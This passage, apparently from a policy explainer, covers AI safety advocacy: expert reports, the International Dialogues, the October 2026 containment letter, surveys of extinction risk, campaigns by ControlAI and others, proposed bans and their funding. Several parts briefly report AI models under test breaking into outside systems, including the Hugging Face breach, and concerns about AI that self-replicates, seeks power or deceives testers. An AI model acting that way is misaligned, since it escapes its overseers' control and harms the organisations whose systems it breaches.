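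Independent writers had full discretion over the content of the International AI Safety Report, and the panel gave only technical feedback. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the warnings about superintelligence, was a senior adviser, and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta reviewed drafts.

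Wide participation makes the report harder to dismiss as one faction's work, but its conclusions are often broad. For example, it describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically. Choosing which subjects to cover also involves a judgement about what matters. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from frontier AI.

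The United Nations General Assembly set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* likened it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Like the IPCC, the UN panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Its members serve in a personal capacity.

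Governments approve the main IPCC summaries line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording but makes the result harder for them to disown. The Safety Report needs no government's approval, so it can be finished faster and worded more bluntly, but officials can also ignore it more easily.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, signs petitions, and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. The report's standing probably helps him as an advocate, but his advocacy also gives governments that dislike it an easy reason to discount the report.

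### The International Dialogues and the October 2026 letter

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为* (2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026. The scientists spend a few days together and sign a statement, in which they usually ask governments for something specific.

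In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation, seek power, launch cyberattacks on their own or deceive their testers. The signatories included Zhang, a former president of Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In Venice, they suggested that governments, philanthropists and companies fund independent research on how to verify that AI systems are safe.

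The London statement is mostly about people misusing AI. It predicts that criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and warns that dangerous biological abilities are spreading in the same way, though more slowly. The scientists say governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They call for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

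The choice of subject was shrewd because the American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear an attack on their power grids, and neither has to believe that AI will escape human control to want protection. Governments accepted the ban on blinding lasers partly because they could picture their own soldiers as victims. The statement mentions loss of control only towards the end, as a further danger that the cyber problem should warn people about. People will also be able to check the forecast about cyberattacks by the spring of 2027, unlike an estimate of extinction risk.

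On 13 October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, published an open letter with a still narrower subject. Models under test had recently broken into other organisations' systems in several incidents, including the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* quotes David Lie of the University of Toronto as saying that worry about models breaking out during tests had directly prompted the letter.

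dpa-AFX quoted the letter's three demands:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately. At first they should "air-gap" the models, which means cutting them off from outside networks.
- An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving such models internet access, and keep a record of containment failures.
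- Organisations should have to report security incidents to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The demands resemble Asilomar more than a pause, since work could continue inside containment, which could loosen as methods improved. An air gap is a familiar security measure that an inspector could in principle check, although many commercial uses of AI need internet access. The signatories blamed poor security as well as the power of the models. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, their letter called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

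The early political response was unenthusiastic. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a separate idea for an international council on technological stability.

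### Skill in building AI and skill in forecasting

A scientist who knows how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily know what it will do to wages, elections or war. Those effects depend on how companies, governments and criminals behave, which computer scientists don't study. Hinton has been fairly frank about this. In 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

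AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers for such estimates since 2016. It released its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

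In its central question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who feared that people would survive but permanently lose power could therefore give a high number. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. It also asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

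| Survey taken | Respondents | Median date for machines doing every task | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 people answered this version of the extinction question, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, noted that their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Across three versions of the question in 2024, about half of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

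Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation could be automated, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably fill every job, so respondents probably did not have one consistent picture of the future. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. The trend is more informative than any single date because AI Impacts asked much the same question each time. Between 2022 and 2024, the answers moved 17 years earlier.

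The low response rate could bias the results in either direction. Worried researchers may be more likely to respond, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

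Forecasters with good records haven't settled the matter either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, put it well below 1 per cent. But the superforecasters also thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by 2025, which it did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, later compared forecasts of AI progress during 2025. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so one year's results did little to show which long-range view was more reliable.

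Panels of risk specialists produce more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk, who rated dangers anonymously and revised their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A very expensive cyberattack could meet that definition, so the result is hard to compare with estimates of extinction. People who have chosen to work on AI risk are also more likely than most to think it serious.

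### How far AI researchers disagree

Researchers who acknowledge a substantial risk don't necessarily want to slow down. AI Impacts asked respondents in 2024 what pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted development to be much slower rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. Seventy-two per cent supported more safety research.

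Eighty-three per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and still worry more about a nearer problem. They suggest that many colleagues agree with Hinton and Bengio that the danger is real, but far fewer support their call for a prohibition.

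LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, is the most prominent dissenter. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are overrated and will not lead to human-level intelligence. He did not sign the October letter, and holds that recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories had also called some of the incidents security lapses, so the two sides partly agree on what went wrong. They disagree about whether the same carelessness would be much more dangerous with more capable models.

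If LeCun is right about language models, the danger may be further off. But he has left Meta to found a company that is trying to build human-level machines by another route, and people would still need a way to control those machines. LeCun thinks engineers can build in suitable objectives and safeguards as they go, much as they made aircraft safe. Russell and Bengio reply that nobody yet knows how to specify such objectives reliably, and that developers should demonstrate safety before they build.

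Narayanan and Kapoor argue from economics and history. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and regulators restrict their use where mistakes could do serious harm. That would leave time to correct errors. They preferred measures that help society withstand many kinds of failure, and feared that strict limits on who may build AI would concentrate power. In 2024 they had also argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, because these estimates rest neither on past records, like those insurers use for accidents, nor on calculations like those astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path.

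Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in careful professions such as medicine. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research inside a few companies before the rest of the economy adopted it. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems each week, though adoption was probably below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures weaken the comparison with electricity but don't refute it, since millions of people can use a chatbot before their employers reorganise work around it.

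The objection to probabilities is stronger, and Hinton partly concedes it in his remark. Governments may still have reason to act, because a government that ignores a risk is also guessing its size. Testing and incident reporting are easier to defend under this uncertainty than a prohibition, since they do less harm if the fears prove wrong, and they produce evidence either way.

### Whether endorsement changes minds

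Some of the best experiments on expert endorsement concern climate change. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants then thought that more scientists agreed, and their own belief in climate change and worry about it increased slightly, but the message did not directly increase their support for public action.

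Politicians may be more responsive. Lee (2022) gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences both moved towards the evidence, even when the findings were awkward for their party.

Audiences at public talks are a poor guide to what the wider public would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60 per cent. When AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in 2023, the median was 5 per cent. The general public is already less optimistic about AI than experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next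 twenty years, but only 17 per cent of American adults did.

Većkalov and Lee both tested messages about findings that experts largely accept. AI campaigners can truthfully say that about half of surveyed researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but they cannot claim that researchers agree on slowing AI development, because as many prefer faster progress as slower.

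## How nonprofits build open letters, coalitions and parliamentary campaigns

Senior scientists provide much of the authority behind calls for limits on AI, but nonprofits do most of the organising. They write the texts, collect signatures and arrange meetings with politicians. Between March 2023 and March 2026 they published five prominent texts. One only states a priority, while another calls for a government ban on superintelligence.

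### How an open letter works

An organiser begins with a text that people who disagree about much else can sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy. Adding another sentence would have given some people a reason not to sign, since people who accept the danger often disagree about what to do.

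The organiser then approaches a few prominent people in private. Their names reassure the next people on the list and give reporters a story on launch day. The extinction statement was published with more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines timed its launch for the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, when world leaders were in New York, and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa presented it there.

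Organisers can announce the same statement repeatedly as it gains signatures. In November 2025, ControlAI (2025), a British campaign group, announced that 85 UK politicians supported its call for regulation. Less than a week later it announced that Lord Goldsmith was the 90th supporter. Such counts are reliable only if organisers verify the signatures. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 briefly carried false signatures, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, and the institute had to hold back new names while it verified them.

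Campaigners then take the text to legislators, who seldom have time to read the research but can see who is worried. ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers opens by citing the 2023 sentence on the risk of extinction from AI. MPs have adopted similar wording. In a Commons exchange quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one asked a minister about warnings from "leading scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates" that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats.

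People who sign a one-sentence statement about priorities may later find their names linked to another text, or the statement used to support a bill they have never read. The Epoch Times reported in December 2025 that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign. According to the correction in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, ControlAI's page had only mentioned them as signatories of the 2023 statement.

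### Five texts compared

| Text | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk; over 30,000 in all | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, heads of three leading AI companies | Campaigners and politicians still cite it |
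| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 prominent people at launch, including ten Nobel laureates | No agreement by October 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice | Lawmakers proposed bans in Britain and the United States in September 2026 |
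| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 34 principles | Unions, faith groups, conservative and progressive bodies | An alliance, but no law so far |

The extinction statement is the only one of the five that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and it committed them to nothing. None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier, which specified a threshold and how long the pause should last. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk signed it, but announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

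The pause letter had more effect on politicians than on companies. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded with an open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a summit. Britain announced the Bletchley Park summit in June, eight days after the extinction statement was published. The pause letter and the extinction statement may not have caused what followed, because ChatGPT had already made AI urgent for governments.

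The Global Call set a deadline of the end of 2026, but it only gave examples of possible red lines and left governments to choose among them. With less than three months left, they have not agreed on any, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The experts who signed the letter of October 2026 were still asking for an international body to set standards. The landmine treaty took only fourteen months from Lloyd Axworthy's invitation to the signing ceremony, but Axworthy had a group of willing governments from the start. A missed deadline can still embarrass someone, but the Global Call was addressed to governments in general, so no particular government has to explain the failure.

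The Statement on Superintelligence attracted an unusually wide range of signatories for such a strong demand. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti listed Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, alongside Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people have since added their names. The statement's conditions probably helped, because it did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support. Russell could therefore sign it without regarding it as a ban in the usual sense. Legislators who wanted to turn it into law had to settle these questions themselves.

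### How the 2026 coalition reached unions and churches

The Future of Life Institute announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration in New Orleans on 4 March 2026. In the launch release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) described the coalition as including faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. Bannon was again among the supporters.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the organisers sorted the 34 principles into five categories: human control of AI, concentration of power, the quality of human life, personal freedom, and corporate accountability. A group that cares little about extinction can still find principles it supports. Campaigners against landmines similarly attached a new rule to principles people already accepted.

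The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of about forty organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Many had complaints about AI before anyone asked them about superintelligence. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over studios' use of digital replicas of performers. Parents' groups worry about what chatbots say to children.

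Unions and churches bring members, local branches and long-standing relationships with legislators, none of which an AI safety nonprofit can build quickly. But they also answer to their members, whose priorities may differ from the nonprofit's. If Congress offered strong rules on chatbots for children but nothing on superintelligence, a parents' group could reasonably accept and stop campaigning, leaving the Future of Life Institute without part of its coalition. Readers can't tell from a shared declaration how much each signatory would give up for the principles it cares about least.

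### The organisations and their disagreements

The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It is the field's most experienced organiser of open letters, and it also lobbies and gives grants. The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, mainly does research, and it also provides computing power to other researchers. Its lobbying arm backed a Californian bill to require safety testing of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

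PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and depends largely on volunteers, who protest outside AI companies but also work less publicly. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from the group for helping him prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). ControlAI has fewer than 15 staff and concentrates on meeting lawmakers.

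The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of these nonprofits. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe, but its leaders came to believe that this research would not succeed in time and turned to persuading the public. In September 2025, two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. That November, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty.

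The draft would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Members would also have to place any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a monitored facility. The draft answers most of the questions left unanswered in the open letters, but no government has taken it up.

These groups disagree about how much to ask for. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for "pacing" the technology, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, objected that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. If superintelligence would escape control whenever it was built, a delay would only postpone the disaster, and a test before release would come too late because the dangerous system would already exist. Supporters of smaller steps can answer that a delay gives researchers time to find a method of control.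 A testing law also has a better chance of passing than a prohibition, and it would give governments inspectors and experience they would need to enforce one later.

Some campaigners hope that demands for a ban will at least make testing laws look moderate. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested a similar idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using experiments about climate and animal rights groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in its movement used radical tactics, but a radical agenda alone did not have this effect. ControlAI and MIRI have radical aims but conventional tactics, so they may not help moderate groups much in this way.

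### How advocates choose their goals

For his 2024 article *Existential Advocacy*, the legal scholar John Bliss studied lawyers and other legal advocates who work on threats to humanity's survival. He interviewed 53 people and observed the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, from the inside. In what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", the advocates use formal procedures to compare possible goals and strategies, look for those with the greatest impact, and try to limit the influence of their own cognitive biases.

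The advocates in Bliss's study start by asking which problem matters most, whereas lawyers who work for social change usually start from a community with a grievance. Bliss cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand each from climate change and nuclear war. Anyone who ranks causes by these estimates will work on AI, although the estimates are largely a matter of judgement.

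Bliss found that this method creates tensions when advocates try to mobilise a wider movement. A union cannot easily drop its members' concerns just because an analyst ranks them lower. One interviewee said lawmakers have a similar difficulty and ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Advocates also claim to represent future generations, who cannot correct them. Critics say the movement distracts from present injustices.

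### ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

ControlAI began writing to British lawmakers in December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff briefed politicians on the risk of extinction and then asked each one to sign a four-sentence statement. The statement cites scientists' warnings and distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligent systems, which it calls a danger to national and global security. It ends by urging the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban.

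Two outside supporters of ControlAI, one of whom writes as lgonza, analysed its results in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. Much of their data comes from ControlAI.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after being briefed, so briefings produced at most about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so politicians must have signed by email or before their meeting. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that British subscribers sent.

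A success rate of nearly half is high for cold outreach, but it would probably fall if ControlAI could brief everyone, because politicians who agree to meet an unfamiliar group are likely to be more interested than those who ignore the invitation. The request was also easier than it looks, at least for Labour members, because their party had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto. Signing the parts about extinction and security took more courage. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained more than a year after the manifesto that the government had still not introduced a bill.

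lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of more than 130 MPs, then fell to 49 after the 2024 election, which shows the value of recruiting from several parties.

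Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is the more useful comparison for anyone who wants a law. It launched in 2005 with 120 to 150 staff and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. A motion in favour of a climate bill was signed by 412 MPs, or 64 per cent, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. ControlAI has the support of about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent. Signing a parliamentary motion is a weaker commitment than endorsing a statement on extinction, but ministers would find 412 MPs much harder to ignore than 46.

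ControlAI also has little contact with the people who decide which bills the government introduces. Public records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Companies had much other business with ministers, so the figures do not measure lobbying against regulation. ControlAI had recruited mostly backbenchers and peers, who can hold debates and propose amendments but usually cannot get a bill through without the government.

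### What followed in Parliament

The first results were two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the one on 8 January and said Parliament had perhaps five years to protect the country from superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, a speaker recalled the Warnock committee on fertility treatment (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). The committee proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos in 1984, and Britain agreed to it before scientists could keep embryos alive that long.

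In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. In early June, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* still listed it as not considered. The bill then went to the Lords.

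ControlAI had meanwhile changed what it asked for. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the original statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition. Once lawmakers understood the issue better, ControlAI's staff began arguing for prohibition. They wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026.

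The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government declined to support this one. It did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By mid-October, Parliament had not enacted any of ControlAI's proposals.

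The campaign's supporters do not all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead it, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean guardrails and recognition of the threat. She also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. These goals are compatible if the money goes to specialised systems, but a government could cite her to justify a programme to catch up with American developers.

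### Canada and the US Congress

In June 2026 ControlAI launched a Canadian campaign with a more demanding statement. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* says the statement calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and that MPs and senators from several parties signed it. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada had met about 100 lawmakers by the spring, and the lawmakers' interest led to parliamentary hearings where Miotti, Tegmark and others testified.

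By August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claimed more than 30 Canadian supporters. That is about three for every ten lawmakers ControlAI had met there by the spring, compared with nearly half in Britain. The Canadian campaign's stronger demand may explain the difference, though the campaign had been running for only two months.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled its contents on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen.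 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

ControlAI has offered congressional offices of both parties a narrower draft bill, which would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day Sanders announced his. Their bill relies on voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*.

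The two bans also had to define which systems they covered. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer could argue for years about whether an existing model already does so. Sobel's bill instead covers systems able to damage national security by displacing or subverting human authorities. That is closer to what campaigners fear, but a company might not know whether the bill covered its model until training was finished.

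## Disputes over the funding and industry ties of AI safety advocates

Nonprofits that want limits on AI get most of their money from a few rich donors, several of whom invested early in AI companies. Some critics conclude that these donors profit from alarm about AI, while others conclude that the donors keep campaigners from asking for too much.

### Who pays

Many of the donors sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford around 2009 and encourages people to use evidence and calculation to work out how they can do the most good. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its AI grants totalled $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. According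 to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These sums are for technical research, security and building up the field, so they don't measure spending on campaigns.

Coefficient Giving has looked for other donors, who provided more than $200 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That total covers all its causes, including global health. For AI, it still relies on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient staff expect about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026, according to their post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

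Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a large quantity of the cryptocurrency shiba inu. He expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for the coins, but it raised about $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* shows the institute's revenue rising from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021.

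The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million given to other charities, according to its *Finances* page. It did little fundraising that year and drew on what it calls "funds functioning as an endowment". Yet the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show total assets of only $6.35 million in 2024. At least some of Buterin's gift must therefore be in other legal entities, which the *Finances* page does not name.

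The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what the main grantmakers gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. Its figures are rough. For example, it reached $350 million for Longview by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. It may also count some money twice. Its figure for Coefficient's 2025 giving is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it counts a different set of grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Tie to AI companies |
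|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Main donors placed Anthropic shares in a nonprofit vehicle |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, who funds it, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic |

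AI companies and their staff are also becoming donors. Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards. The company says its terms rule out spending the money on elections. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By May the company's valuation had risen to $965 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $97 billion if the founders' stakes hadn't shrunk. Much of this money may go to causes such as fighting malaria.

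Some members of Congress object to founders' donations of shares on tax grounds. A founder who donates shares can deduct their full value from taxable income and never pays tax on the gain, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*.

### Fellowships and movement of staff

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government. In October 2023, Politico reported that the organization had funded AI fellows through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and for the House and Senate committees most concerned with AI.

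The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress as fellows since 1973, and offices with small staffs welcome them. Unlike Open Philanthropy, which had a programme on the dangers of AI, the association is a general scientific society with no particular view of AI to promote. A fellow who shares the funder's outlook can influence which risks an office takes seriously, even without instructions from the funder.

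Similar ties existed in London in 2023. A think tank funded mainly by Tallinn's fund was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the government for one day a week. One of the first researchers on the government taskforce that became AISI had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and the taskforce's chair had invested in Anthropic. Luke Kemp, of a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded, had reservations about such placements because he thought people so closely connected to the bodies they wanted to regulate could not expect others to trust them to regulate fairly.

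Some people have worked in industry, in government and at organisations funded by philanthropy. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. He now leads Resolution, a research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Governments would find it hard to avoid hiring from industry, because few people who have never worked at a leading company know how its models are built and tested.

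Advocates helped start some of the AI companies. Campos and Schiff report that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, disclosed at the time that he lived with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

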